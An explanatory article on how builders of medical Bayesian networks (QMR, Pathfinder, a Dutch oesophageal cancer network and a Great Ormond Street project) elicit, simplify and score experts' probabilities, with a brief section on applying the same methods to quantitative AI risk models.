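# Expert probabilities in medical Bayesian networks and in AI risk models

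## What is a Bayesian network, and where do its probabilities come from?

A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects in which every item has probabilities. Medical researchers started building these networks in the 1980s to help doctors diagnose patients, and other researchers now build them to estimate the risks of artificial intelligence. Older papers call them "belief networks", "probabilistic networks" or "knowledge maps". Getting the probabilities is harder than drawing the diagram, because a network of useful size needs thousands of them and nobody has data for most of them.

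*Probability Elicitation for Belief Networks* (Renooij, 2001) explains why people building these networks ask experts for probabilities. Patient databases are often incomplete, biased or too small, and published studies hardly ever report the exact probability the network needs. For example, a study might give the share of cancer patients who lose weight, when the builder needs the share among patients whose tumour has already spread to the liver. Builders therefore turn to people who have seen many cases, and asking them in a structured way is called elicitation. Renooij judged that experts can help draw the arrows well enough, but that getting the numbers out of them is "a far harder task".

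### One disease, one finding

The smallest useful network has two variables, a disease and a finding (a symptom, sign or test result) that the disease tends to cause. An arrow runs from the disease to the finding, which makes the disease the finding's parent. Each variable has a conditional probability table, which lists its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. The disease has no parents, so its table holds one number, the prior probability that a person has the disease, before any examination. Suppose this is 1%. The finding has one parent with two possible values, so its table holds two numbers, for example a 90% chance of the finding in people with the disease and a 5% chance in people without it.

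Now a patient shows the finding. Out of 10,000 people like this one, 100 have the disease, and 90 of those show the finding. The other 9,900 are healthy, and 495 of them show it too. So 585 people show the finding, and 90 of them, about 15%, have the disease. The finding has raised the patient's probability of disease from 1% to 15%, but the patient is still probably healthy.

Heckerman (1991), in *Probabilistic Similarity Networks*, gives the usual reason for asking an expert for all three numbers rather than for the diagnosis itself. People, including experts, break the rules of probability when they reason under uncertainty. A program that copies an expert's conclusions will copy those mistakes, but one that takes only the numbers from the expert and combines them by arithmetic avoids at least that kind of error.

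The same calculation is quicker in odds. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the finding is if the patient has the disease than if not, which here is 0.90 divided by 0.05, or 18. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 18 to 99, which is again a probability of about 15%. If the patient does not have the finding, the likelihood ratio is 0.10 divided by 0.95, about 0.105, and the probability of disease drops to roughly 0.1%.

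Odds make it easy to add evidence. A second finding with a likelihood ratio of 6 raises the odds from 18:99 to 108:99, or a probability of 52%. A likelihood ratio of zero makes the odds zero, and no later evidence can raise them. Heckerman encountered this problem with Pathfinder, a program for diagnosing lymph node diseases. In preliminary tests, an early version got more than 10 percent of cases wrong because the expert had entered zero for findings that were merely unlikely in the correct disease.

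Multiplying likelihood ratios like this is valid only if the findings are independent once the disease is known, and often they aren't. Shwe, Middleton and colleagues (1991), in *Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base*, give the example of an overactive parathyroid gland, which raises the level of calcium in the blood. The calcium then causes both muscle weakness and constipation. Even in a patient known to have the gland disorder, constipation makes weakness more likely, because it suggests that the calcium is high. Treating the two as separate evidence counts the calcium twice. A builder can fix this by adding calcium to the network as a variable, but then has to find more probabilities.

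### Reasoning backwards and forwards

People can use a network to diagnose, reasoning from observed effects back to their cause, as with the patient, or to predict, reasoning from causes forward to an event that nobody has observed yet. For instance, before any examination, the chance that the next person will show the finding is 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05, or 5.85%.

How much a wrong probability matters depends on the direction of reasoning. Suppose the true prior for a disease is 2% and the builder entered 1%. If the patient has three independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 18, the probability of the disease comes out at 98% with the wrong prior and 99% with the right one, so the error has little effect. This is part of why Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues (1996), in *Why Is Diagnosis Using Belief Networks Insensitive to Imprecision in Probabilities?*, found that diagnoses held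 up surprisingly well after they added random noise to the inputs. In a forward chain of four steps that must all succeed, each with a 50% chance, the chance of reaching the end is about 6%. If one step really has a 25% chance, the right answer is 3%, and there are no findings to correct the estimate.

### How the tables grow

With one parent, the finding's table had two entries. With two parents it has four, and with three it has eight, because the table needs an entry for every combination of present and absent causes. A finding with ten such causes needs 2^10, or 1,024, probabilities. If each cause can be absent, mild or severe, the finding needs 3^10, or 59,049.

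Data can't fill a table like that. If ten diseases each affect 1% of patients and occur independently, a given pair occurs together in about one patient in 10,000, and a given trio in one in a million. Most of the rows describe patients no hospital has ever seen. Experts haven't seen such patients either, so asking them doesn't obviously help.

### The noisy-OR

The common way to reduce the number of probabilities needed is to assume that the causes don't interfere with one another and ask for one number per cause. This number, the link probability, is the chance that the cause, acting alone, produces the effect. One more number, the leak probability, is the chance that the effect appears when none of the listed causes is present. Provan (1995), in *Abstraction in Belief Networks*, treats the leak as a stand-in for every possible cause the builder left out.

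The effect stays away only if each of the causes present fails to produce it and the leak fails as well. If the failures are independent, their probabilities multiply, and that gives the rule known as the noisy-OR:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − leak) × the product of (1 − link) over the causes that are present

Take a leak of 0.05, and two causes A and B with links of 0.6 and 0.5.

| Causes present | Calculation | Probability of the effect |
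|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 − 0.95 | 0.05 |
| A only | 1 − 0.95 × 0.4 | 0.62 |
| B only | 1 − 0.95 × 0.5 | 0.525 |
| Both | 1 − 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.81 |

Three numbers have filled four rows, which is no great saving. But with ten causes, eleven numbers fill all 1,024 rows.

When an expert is asked how often a finding occurs in patients with a disease, the answer is not the link probability, because some of those patients would have had the finding anyway. If the answer is 10% and the leak is 5%, the link probability is only about 5.3%, since 0.05 + 0.053 × 0.95 comes to 0.10. Using the expert's answer as the link probability can nearly double a weak link, as it does here, but it makes little difference to a strong one (the 90% finding has a link probability of about 89.5%).

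The rule suits causes that act independently of each other. Shwe and colleagues give the example of a test for blood in the stool. An inflamed pouch in the bowel wall can bleed, and so can a tumour in the right colon, but whether one bleeds has little to do with whether the other does.

The noisy-OR rule fails worst when causes must act together. The malaria drug primaquine can destroy red blood cells in people who have an inherited shortage of the enzyme G6PD. An ordinary dose is mostly harmless to people without the shortage, and the shortage is usually harmless without a trigger. If the drug and the shortage each have a link of 0.01, and the leak is also 0.01, the noisy-OR gives someone with both about a 3% chance of this reaction. If the true figure is 50%, the links can't be raised to match it without overstating what each cause does alone, so the builder has to write out the full probability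 table for that variable. The rule also can't represent a protective cause, because adding a cause can only raise the probability.

A milder problem arises when two causes act through the same intermediate state. Suppose two diseases each have an 80% chance of raising blood calcium, and high calcium has a 50% chance of producing muscle weakness. A patient with both diseases has a 48% chance of weakness. A noisy-OR that links each disease directly to weakness with a probability of 0.4 gives 64%, because it treats the two diseases as independent chances of causing weakness. Adding calcium to the network as an intermediate variable fixes this, and can also reduce the number of probabilities needed. Provan points out that an intermediate state with m causes and n effects takes m + n links, while direct arrows would take m × n. But clinicians see diseases and findings, and rarely see the states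 between them. Adding such states to one part of an existing knowledge base took its developers two extra person-years.

### Turning a doctor's scale into probabilities

Edward Shortliffe, who built the early diagnostic program Mycin, recalls in the foreword to Heckerman's book that medical AI researchers in the early 1970s tried probability theory and tended to abandon it. One reason was that someone would have to assess a very large number of conditional probabilities and keep them up to date. The researchers made up their own scoring schemes instead. A well-known one was used in INTERNIST-1, a University of Pittsburgh program for diagnosis in general internal medicine that was succeeded by Quick Medical Reference (QMR).

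The INTERNIST-1 knowledge base listed the findings that go with each disease and gave each finding a frequency weight from 1 to 5 for "how often patients with the disease have the finding". More than 20 person-years went into it as it grew into QMR. Shwe and colleagues wanted to keep that work but base it on proper probabilities. Their network has 534 diseases, 4,040 findings and 40,740 arrows from diseases to findings. With an average of ten arrows per finding, full tables would have needed at least four million probabilities, so they used the noisy-OR instead.

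For the links, they asked R. Miller, one of the main developers of both programs, for a range of probabilities for each weight, and used the middle of each range. From the lowest weight to the highest, the link probabilities were 0.025, 0.20, 0.50, 0.80 and 0.985. All 40,740 links therefore get their probabilities from five numbers, based on one developer's reading of the scale. The conversion also falls into the wording trap, at least on paper, because the weights describe how often patients with a disease have a finding, while the network uses them as the chance that the disease alone causes it.

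The team derived the leaks indirectly, using the "import" score that INTERNIST-1 also gave each finding. The score measures how much a doctor needs to explain the finding, from 1 for something common in healthy people to 5 for something a diagnosis must account for. One team member estimated, for each of 44 findings, the chance that a significant disease caused it. The team then fitted a straight line from import scores to those estimates and used it for every finding in the network. For example, if the listed diseases produce a finding in 10% of patients, and 80% of its occurrences come from such diseases, the leak is 0.10 × 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.025. The leaks ranged from 0.153 for a fast heartbeat to 0.000000058 for findings such as a blood culture that grows the tularaemia bacterium. The line accounted for only 41% of the variation in the 44 estimates, so any single leak is a rough guess.

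Only the priors came from counting, using American records of about 192,000 patients discharged from hospitals in 1984. But only about 60% of the disease names had a close match among the official codes, and the team used clinical experience to replace figures that looked badly off. The priors ran from 0.02 for asthma, angina and diabetes down to 0.00002 for a rare hormonal syndrome. These are rates among hospital inpatients, so a family doctor would need different ones.

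The conversion lost some knowledge. The original included links between diseases, but the network has none, although a narrowed aortic valve makes heart failure much more likely. The network also treats a history of smoking as an effect of a heart attack, because it requires every finding to be an effect of something. Shwe and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions are wrong in places. They planned to test the simple version first and then fix whatever mattered most. Henrion and colleagues report that it performed about as well as QMR itself.

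### Asking fewer questions

The QMR team already had a collection of judgements, but Heckerman had to get his from Bharat Nathwani, an expert in lymph-node pathology. A pathologist looks at a slice of lymph node under the microscope and uses about 100 features to choose among more than 60 diseases. This is hard, and Heckerman cites studies in which non-specialists disagreed with the experts up to half the time.

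Early versions of Pathfinder took all the features to be independent given the disease. Heckerman and Nathwani knew this was false, and in 1986 they tried to draw the missing arrows but couldn't. Heckerman would ask whether, given any disease, seeing one feature changed Nathwani's belief about another. Nathwani would sometimes reply that he had never thought about the two features at the same time, because they helped to separate different groups of diseases and he never confused one group with the other.

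Heckerman's solution was to ask only about the comparisons that Nathwani made at the microscope. In a similarity network, the expert first draws lines between pairs of diseases that people are likely to mix up, until every disease is connected to every other, directly or through other diseases. For each line, the expert then draws a small network with only the features that help tell those two diseases apart. Overlaying the small networks gives the full network. Heckerman proved that, under certain conditions, the full network includes every feature that matters and nothing that the small ones don't imply.

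His teaching example is a child with a sore throat and five possible causes: a viral infection, strep throat, mononucleosis, tonsillar cellulitis (an infection of the tonsil) and an abscess beside the tonsil. Four lines connect the diseases, each with its own small network. A muffled voice helps to tell the abscess from the cellulitis and does not appear in the other three networks. So it must be equally probable in every disease except the abscess, and the expert gives two sets of probabilities for it instead of five.

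A second device, the partition, takes this further. For each feature, the expert groups together diseases that the feature doesn't help distinguish, then gives one set of probabilities per group. Spots on the palate are likely in strep throat and cellulitis and unlikely in the other three diseases, so again two sets are enough. Experts seem to find this grouping easy, since they can tell that a feature doesn't help distinguish two diseases even if they don't know how common it is in either.

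The lymph node network needed 74,854 probabilities, but Nathwani supplied only 13,736 of them because the rest followed from the groups. Drawing the similarity lines took 3 hours, drawing the small networks took 32, and assessing the probabilities took 39. The earlier version of Pathfinder, which falsely assumed independence, needed 16,620 probabilities, and assessing them took about the same time as assessing the new ones.

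Grouping diseases may have improved the probabilities as well as reducing their number. Nathwani could rarely give the same probability twice to more than one significant figure, so assessing similar diseases one at a time introduced small random differences, which the program treated as evidence. Cell death, for example, depends on how aggressive a disease is, and grouping equally aggressive diseases removed these spurious differences. When he compared the old and new probabilities for about ten features side by side, he strongly preferred the new ones, although he could tell which set was which.

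There are reasons for caution. Assessing 13,736 probabilities in 39 hours means about one every ten seconds, which can't have left much time to think about any of them. Pathfinder had one expert, and he was already comfortable with probability. Heckerman's proof also requires that no probability be exactly zero. Pathfinder had many zeros, so Nathwani checked the full network by eye, which he had been unable to do at the start. This took more than eight hours, and he called the process "quite painful".

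### The same tool for AI risk

An AI risk model starts from a scenario, such as criminals using an AI system to break into company networks, and follows it step by step from the dangerous capability to the harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage a success does. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) mentions medical diagnosis among the earlier uses of Bayesian networks, and gives two reasons to use them for AI risk. The arrows show that the later stages of an attack depend on the earlier ones, and the estimates can be updated as test results and incident reports come in. Since there are hardly any past cases to count, most of the numbers come from experts, and the calculation tends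 to run forwards from capability to harm, as it does in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). The noisy-OR, which was important in making the QMR network possible, is the wrong rule for an attack whose stages must all succeed, because those causes have to act together.

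## How did builders get hundreds of probabilities from clinicians?

Nathwani was already comfortable with probability when he gave Heckerman 13,736 numbers. Most clinicians aren't, and a 1990s project at the Netherlands Cancer Institute shows how much harder that makes it to get probabilities from them. The institute treated about 80 people a year for oesophageal cancer. Its doctors chose treatments using a standard protocol based on only a few facts about the patient. Three quarters of patients responded well, and the rest had complications of varying severity.

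*Probabilities for a probabilistic network* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 2002) describes a project to build a Bayesian network that would help fit treatment to the patient better. The team worked with two of the institute's cancer specialists, who co-wrote the paper. Drawing the arrows was fairly easy. In 11 interviews the team asked questions such as "What could cause this effect?" and drew an arrow from each cause to its effect. The full network had over 70 variables and needed more than 4,000 probabilities. The team started with the part that works out the cancer's stage, meaning how deep the tumour has grown and how far it has spread. That part had 39 variables and needed 900 probabilities.

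### Why the literature and the records fell short

The team searched the medical literature thoroughly and could use almost none of it. Papers often gave the probability of a symptom in people with the cause, but not in people without it, and a network needs both. Other papers gave the reverse of the probability needed. A paper might report that 70% of patients with oesophageal cancer smoke, when the network needs the chance that a smoker has the cancer. If a quarter of adults smoke and one adult in 10,000 has the cancer, a smoker's chance of having it is 0.70 × 0.0001 / 0.25, or about 3 in 10,000. This calculation needs two figures besides the 70%, and all three must describe the same population.

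Many papers didn't describe their patients properly or had studied patients very unlike the institute's. Nobody had published probabilities for the states that doctors can't observe directly.

Hospital records weren't a good source of probabilities either, because the disease is rare in the Netherlands. The team collected the records of 156 patients treated between 1978 and 1985, but 13 of the 39 variables didn't appear in them. Some combinations of features were also missing. For example, no patient had a short, ulcerating tumour that grew only part of the way round the oesophagus. The team kept these records for testing the network, so the two oncologists were the only source of probabilities.

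### What went wrong with the standard methods

The team first tried several methods that decision analysts had developed for getting probabilities from experts. The oncologists had little or no experience of expressing what they knew as numbers.

The simplest tool was a horizontal line marked 0, 50 and 100. For a patient with a given kind of tumour, the oncologists marked the chances that the patient could swallow solid food, only pureed food, only liquids or nothing, all on the same line. The team hoped seeing the four marks together would keep the total from exceeding 100%. But the oncologists said the line gave them "very little to go by", and they tended to space their marks evenly, which looked neat but did not reflect patients' chances.

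The team also wrote its questions in mathematical notation, with the event to the left of a vertical bar and the patient's features to the right. The oncologists were still mixing up the two sides after several interviews.

Another method was to ask the oncologists to imagine 100 patients with a certain kind of tumour and say how many could swallow only liquids. Renooij explains that people make fewer errors of logic with counts than with probabilities, and they notice more easily when their answers add up to more than 100. But the method works badly for a rare disease. The whole hospital saw about 80 of these patients a year, with tumours of every shape and length, and the oncologists couldn't picture 100 who were alike.

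The last method was a gamble, which let experts give a probability without naming a number. The expert chooses between two lotteries with the same prizes, say a two-week holiday or a chocolate bar. One awards the holiday if a patient's tumour is longer than 10 cm, and the other awards it with a probability that the interviewer sets. If the expert prefers the tumour lottery when the other offers 20%, prefers the other when it offers 40%, and has no preference at 30%, then the expert's probability that the tumour is longer than 10 cm is 30%.

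The oncologists found the lotteries hard to imagine because many of the situations were rare or unethical. Renooij gives the example of winning a holiday if a patient dies. Each lottery also took too long for the oncologists to go through thousands of them.

A simpler gamble asks the expert to choose between a sure sum of money and a lottery, but the choice depends on the expert's attitude to risk as well as their belief. If the prize is $10,000, a risk-neutral expert who believes the chance of winning is 30% should want about $3,000 to give up the lottery. A cautious expert with the same belief might accept $2,000, and the interviewer would record 20%.

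The team spent over a year on these methods, on and off, without success. Van der Gaag and colleagues thought more training would have prevented some of the problems, but that even well-trained experts couldn't have assessed thousands of probabilities this way.

### Short descriptions and a scale with words

In the method that finally worked, each question briefly described a patient. One question asked the oncologists to consider a patient with a polypoid tumour (one that grows as a lump into the passage) less than 5 cm long, and to judge how likely it was that the tumour had reached the muscle layer of the oesophagus wall but no further. Because the question was about one patient, they didn't have to picture a hundred patients. The descriptions reminded the oncologists of particular people they had treated and rarely needed explaining.

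Beside each question stood a vertical line with seven numbers on one side and seven expressions on the other.

| Number | Nearby expression |
|---|---|
| 100 | (almost) certain |
| 85 | probable |
| 75 | expected |
| 50 | fifty-fifty |
| 25 | uncertain |
| 15 | improbable |
| 0 | (almost) impossible |

The expressions came from earlier studies by Renooij and Witteman, some of whose subjects came from medicine. The researchers asked one group which expressions they commonly used, a second group to put the seven most frequent in order, and a third to judge how far apart each pair was. They turned those distances into positions on a line from 0 to 100. In a final study, subjects made the same decisions whether they read the word or the number. The researchers placed the expressions near the numbers, not exactly beside them, so that nobody would treat a word as the translation of a number.

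Each probability had its own line, so the oncologists weren't tempted to space their marks evenly. The team printed two or three questions to a page and grouped the questions whose answers had to add up to 100%. The oncologists spread these pages out on the table, marked the easiest ones first, and divided the remaining probability among the harder ones. They argued and corrected each other until they agreed on a mark. When they were unsure, they thought in words and circled a verbal expression. By the later interviews, they were marking the line and writing a number next to it.

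### Trends

The oncologists started using a shortcut that the team hadn't planned. After giving the probabilities for one kind of tumour, they would say that patients with another kind were "10% worse off". The team called these statements trends and encouraged the oncologists to use them.

A trend needs an exact meaning before anyone can calculate with it. The depth of a tumour has four levels, T1 to T4, and T4 is the deepest. After talking to the oncologists, the team read "10% worse off" to mean that, at each level except the deepest, 10% of the patients would have been one level deeper if their tumours had been ulcerating instead of polypoid. So each level loses a tenth of its own patients and gains a tenth of the patients from the level above it in the table. With invented starting figures, it works like this:

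| Depth | Polypoid tumour | Moves out | Moves in | Ulcerating tumour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 30% | 3 | 0 | 27% |
| T2 | 40% | 4 | 3 | 39% |
| T3 | 20% | 2 | 4 | 22% |
| T4 | 10% | 0 | 2 | 12% |

The new column always adds up to 100%. The chance of the deepest level has gone up by a fifth, from 10% to 12%, though a casual listener might expect it to go up by a tenth. Renooij advises interviewers to write down carefully what an expert means by a trend.

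Trends supplied 241 of the 900 probabilities (27%), for 12 of the variables. The adjustments ranged from 0 to 20% in either direction. Trends saved time, but if the starting figures are wrong, so is every set of figures derived from them. A trend can also only shift a distribution by one level, so it can't describe a tumour that behaves completely differently.

### What it cost

The oncologists gave all the probabilities in five interviews of about two hours each, spread over two months. Van der Gaag and colleagues put the pace at 150 to 175 probabilities an hour, or one every 21 to 24 seconds. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 2013), the online copy of an earlier conference paper from 1999, reports 150 to 200 an hour. Either rate would have produced well over 900 probabilities in ten hours, so both presumably cover only the time the oncologists spent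 marking scales, excluding explanations.

The interviewers spent more time than the experts did. They took about 10 hours to prepare the pages for each interview and two to five hours to process the answers afterwards, or 60 to 75 hours in total for the five interviews. The team thought this was worthwhile because the experts could then answer so easily.

The oncologists said the method was much easier than any they had tried before. This may be partly because the year of failed attempts had given them practice in thinking about probabilities.

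### Zeros, anchors and small probabilities

Of the 900 probabilities, 312 were exactly zero and 100 were exactly one, 46% in total. Of these 412 values, 144 belong to the variable for the cancer's stage, where zeros and ones are correct because the stage follows by definition from the depth and the spread. Of the other 756 probabilities, 268 were zero or one, about 35%. That is still a lot of certainty for a disease about which the literature said so little, and zeros had caused wrong diagnoses in Pathfinder.

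The printed numbers may also have attracted marks, but the pull doesn't seem to have been strong. Van der Gaag and colleagues saw a sign of possible bias in the fact that about 54% of all the values fell exactly on one of the seven anchors, but most of those values were zeros and ones. Among the rest, only 16% were on an anchor, or 20% if we leave out the values that came from trends. The oncologists mostly rounded to the nearest 5%. If they had spread their marks evenly over the multiples of 5 from 5 to 95, about 26% would have landed on one of the five anchors in that range. The comparison is rough because their marks weren't evenly spread. They also asked for an extra anchor at 40%, and then gave that answer only seven times.

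A more serious fault is that the scale has too little room at its ends. There is no anchor between 0 and 15, and on a 10 cm line a probability of 1% sits one millimetre from the bottom and 0.1% a tenth of a millimetre, a difference no one can mark with a pen. The oncologists said they never wanted to give such extreme answers. But they also said that oncologists hardly ever call anything "impossible", and that they used "improbable" for chances of 5% or less, whereas the scale put that word at 15%. Renooij notes that a logarithmic scale, on which 10%, 1% and 0.1% are equally far apart, would solve the problem in principle, but that people don't naturally think in logarithmic steps. She suggests that odds may be easier for rare events.

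### Does the scale give better answers?

*Evaluation of a verbal-numerical probability scale* (Witteman and Renooij, 2002) tested the scale on 107 arts and mathematics students, using eight questions with known answers. Half used the scale with words and numbers, and half used it with numbers only. The words made no significant difference to accuracy, and both groups did poorly. For example, the chance that at least two people in a group of 20 share a birthday is 41%, but the average guesses ran from 16% to 26%. The students who had the words were significantly more certain of their answers, which is a doubtful benefit because they weren't significantly more accurate.

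*Medicine in words and numbers* (Witteman, Renooij and Koele, 2007) reports a similar result from 86 Dutch general practitioners who responded to descriptions of everyday cases. They gave much the same probabilities on a scale with words, a scale with numbers and a scale with both, and this time they were equally confident on all three. But half of the least experienced doctors preferred words, while most of those with 19 to 25 years in practice preferred numbers and none preferred words. So the combined scale is a sensible choice mainly because it suits more people, and people who are comfortable will answer more questions.

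Words alone are riskier, because people disagree about what they mean. Mandel and Irwin's *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (2021), an experiment with 1,202 people, found that readers kept closer to an agreed meaning when they saw numbers, with or without words, than when they saw words alone. If the line had shown only words, the oncologists' own understanding of "improbable" would have put wrong numbers into the network.

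Renooij's review described a more careful process than the team used. She recommended training experts on events whose true frequency the interviewer can look up, then telling them how they did. She also cited advice to keep sessions under an hour and said the ideal group has around three experts. The two oncologists had no such training and sat for two hours. Renooij, who helped to design their procedure, accepted that more precise methods usually take longer, but she reported that some researchers thought the quick methods might be as good as the slow ones. She knew of no systematic experiment that compared the methods on a large set of probabilities.

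### Going back for the numbers that matter

The team meant the quick answers to be a first draft. It told the oncologists at the start that rough answers would do, which made them more willing to give any. *Sensitivity analysis* (Coupé, van der Gaag and Habbema, 2000) sets out the rest of the plan. The experts give a rough value for every probability and a range that they are fairly sure contains the true one. The builders then vary each value across its range to see how much the network's answer changes. They keep the values that hardly matter. For each value that matters a lot, they ask whether a better source exists, such as a panel of experts, a new study or one of the slow methods, and whether it is worth the money. They repeat this until the network behaves well, more accuracy would cost too much, or no better information is available.

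The range of plausible values for a probability matters as much as its influence on the result. In their made-up example, a network predicts whether a patient with a tumour that may spread will fall into a coma. Two of its inputs are the chance that a cancer that has spread has reached the brain, and the chance that such a cancer raises the level of calcium in the blood. Moving the brain figure from 0 to 1 changes the probability of coma only from 31% to 34%, while doing the same to the calcium figure changes it from 22% to 34%. But the experts are confident that the calcium figure lies between 75% and 85%, and can only say that the brain figure lies between 5% and 50%. Within those ranges the brain figure changes the result slightly more, so it is the better one to ask about again.

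The oncologists had marked single points rather than ranges, so the team would have had to collect the ranges separately. The team's published results used the first rough values. With these, the network matched the recorded stage for 85% of patients after the team had corrected the records and added three variables.

### Filling a table from a few rows

The Dutch method made each question quicker to answer. Later methods mostly aim to reduce the number of questions. The expert gives a few rows of a conditional probability table, and the builder calculates the others. A trend does this informally, by deriving one row from another. The noisy-OR does it too, but only for causes that are present or absent and act independently. The later methods are for variables with ordered values, such as low, medium and high.

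One of them, the weighted sum algorithm, comes from *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks*. The expert imagines one parent at a time in a particular state, with the other parents in whatever states would normally go with it, and gives the probabilities for that situation. The expert also gives each parent a weight. The algorithm then fills in unfamiliar combinations with weighted averages of those probabilities. Suppose parent A has a weight of 0.7 and parent B 0.3, and the expert gives an 80% chance of a good outcome in the situation that goes with A being high, and 10% in the one that goes with B being low. The row for A high and B low then gets 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 10%, or 59%.

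The ranked nodes method places every state on a scale from 0 to 1. It combines the parents' positions into one, using a weighted average or a rule that leans towards the lowest or the highest parent. It then draws a bell-shaped curve around that position and cuts it off at 0 and 1. Each state's probability is the area under the curve over its part of the scale. The expert, or a specialist working with one, must choose the rule, the weights and the width of the curve.

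InterBeta needs only the best row, with every parent in its most favourable state, and the worst row, with every parent in its least favourable state. It fits a beta distribution to each, which is a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, and uses values between those numbers to fill in the other rows. The default shape numbers are 4 and 1 for the best row and 1 and 4 for the worst. For an outcome with three states, these give the top state an 80% chance in the best row and 1% in the worst. If one of two equally important parents is at its best and the other is at its worst, both shape numbers are halfway, at 2.5. The middle state then gets a little over half of the probability, and the other two get 23% each.

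*Approaches for Reducing Expert Burden in Bayesian Network Parameterization* (Blomaard, Nane and Hanea, 2025) compared how closely several of these methods could rebuild 34 tables that experts had already filled in completely. The tables came from networks about bees, household food supplies and polar bears. The largest, about sea ice, had 72 rows of four probabilities, or 288 in all.

| Method | Numbers the expert must give | Rows where it found the same most likely state |
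|---|---|---|
| InterBeta, best and worst rows only | 8 | 71% |
| InterBeta, plus a weight for each parent | 11 | 76% |
| Ranked nodes | 16 | 57% |
| Functional interpolation (a row for every mix of best and worst parent states) | 32 | 61% to 71% |
| InterBeta, plus a weight for each row | 78 | 82% |

InterBeta needed eleven numbers in place of 288, but its accuracy depended on the weights, because household income mattered far more than anything else in the food network. It identified the most likely state in 67% of the rows of the experts' combined table with equal weights, and in 92% with a separate weight for each parent.

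These scores are the best the methods could do, because a computer chose the inputs that best fitted the full table, and a real expert would have to guess the weights without it. The full tables were also only experts' opinions, so a good score means that a method copies experts well, not that it is right. An expert may also never have seen a case like the best or worst row, just as the oncologists had never seen 100 similar patients. Blomaard and colleagues therefore also tried a version in which experts choose one fairly good row and one fairly bad one that they know. It often did about as well, provided the two rows were far enough apart.

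The choice of method can change a network's results a lot. *Semi-Automatic Quantification of Bayesian Networks for Software Decision Support* (Perkusich, Nunes and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods on two networks from a Brazilian software laboratory, one for choosing product features and one for choosing screen designs. The researchers filled in the larger tables twice, once with the weighted sum algorithm and once with ranked nodes, and kept everything else the same. Collecting the experts' answers for the weighted sums took 93 minutes for six tables and 41 minutes for four. The weighted sums gave the result the experts expected in 13 of 15 test cases, and ranked nodes did so in 8. When the researchers replayed past meetings, both versions put the options the staff had chosen at or near the top.

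The probabilities behind those rankings were very different. For one screen design, the weighted sums gave a 77% chance that its value was low, and ranked nodes gave an 89% chance that it was high. The study was small, with two experts for each network in one organisation, and they had no true values to check against. But they answered for the same diagram both times, so much of the gap came from how the two methods questioned them and filled in the table rows they hadn't given. A team that wants only a shortlist could use either version, but one that multiplies the probability by a cost would reach a different decision with each.

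## How accurate were the clinicians' probabilities?

Testing an expert's probabilities means writing them down first, then counting what happens to real patients. The Dutch team had too few patients to do this properly. *Assessment, criticism and improvement of imprecise subjective probabilities* (Spiegelhalter, Franklin and Bull, 2013, the online copy of a 1989 conference paper) describes a project at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London that came much closer. The hospital received about 200 newborns with suspected heart disease each year. How well they did depended heavily on their condition on arrival, so treatment had to start at the local hospital before the journey. The team was building a program to help Great Ormond Street's doctors diagnose a baby over the telephone, from what the local paediatrician told them.

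Three paediatric cardiologists considered 27 diseases and 24 questions that a doctor might ask on the telephone, such as whether the baby was grunting. Each question had two to five possible answers, and for each disease the cardiologists agreed on the share of newborns for whom each answer would be true. The shares for a question add up to 100%, so the last follows from the others, leaving 999 separate probabilities. The team asked the cardiologists not to be more precise than they could justify, so they gave ranges. They thought, for example, that 30 to 40% of babies with hypoplastic left heart (a left side too small to pump properly) would grunt. Nobody told them how to arrive at a range or exactly what it should mean.

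The team then recorded the next 200 babies on a standard form. Each baby's definite diagnosis came later, in London, from an ultrasound scan of the heart or a thin tube passed into it. The cardiologists had already given their probabilities, so they couldn't have fitted them to these babies.

| Disease | Finding | Cardiologists' estimate | Babies who had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypoplastic left heart | Main problem is heart failure | 90–95% | 18 of 20 (90%) |
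| | Main problem is blue skin (cyanosis) | 5–10% | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| | Grunting | 30–40% | 7 of 19 (37%) |
| Non-urgent heart disease | Main problem is a murmur, with no symptoms | 100% | 11 of 21 (52%) |
| | Main problem is heart failure | 0% | 5 of 21 (24%) |
| | Main problem is cyanosis | 0% | 2 of 21 (10%) |
| | Main problem is something else | 0% | 3 of 21 (14%) |

The clinicians were almost exactly right about hypoplastic left heart. But they were certain that every baby with non-urgent heart disease would have a murmur and otherwise seem well, when nearly half had some other main problem.

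### Scoring a probability

The team measured errors like these with the Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting. For one question about one baby, the answer that occurred counts as 1 and every other answer as 0. The score is half the sum of the squared differences between these values and the stated probabilities. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1.

For a baby with a narrowed aortic valve, the cardiologists gave heart failure a 90 to 95% chance of being the main problem and a murmur alone 2 to 7%. The team took the middle of each range, 92.5% and 4.5%, and scaled them up to 95.4% and 4.6% to add up to 100%. One of these babies had only a murmur, so the score for that question was (0.954² + 0.954²)/2, or 0.91. If the baby had been in heart failure, the score would have been 0.002.

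Squaring the gaps stops experts from improving their scores by exaggerating. Suppose an expert believes that a finding has a 70% chance. If the penalty were the sum of the gaps, it would average 0.84 for the honest answer of 70% and only 0.60 for an answer of 100%. With the Brier score, the average penalty is 0.21 for answering 70% and 0.30 for answering 100%.

The cardiologists' average score was 0.12 over the 3,944 questions with a recorded answer. Someone who said "fifty-fifty" to every yes-or-no question would score 0.25. The cardiologists' averages for individual diseases ranged from 0.08 to 0.22.

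A high score doesn't always mean that the expert was wrong, though, because some diseases look different from one baby to the next. If 35% of babies with hypoplastic left heart grunt, and the expert says 35%, the expert's score is 0.65², or 0.42, for each baby who grunts and 0.35², or 0.12, for each baby who doesn't. The average is 0.2275, and no one could do better without knowing more about each baby. So the team split the score into the part that even a perfectly accurate expert would get, which measures discrimination, and the remainder, which measures calibration. Discrimination is good when the probabilities are close to 0 or 100%, and calibration is good when they match how often the findings occur.

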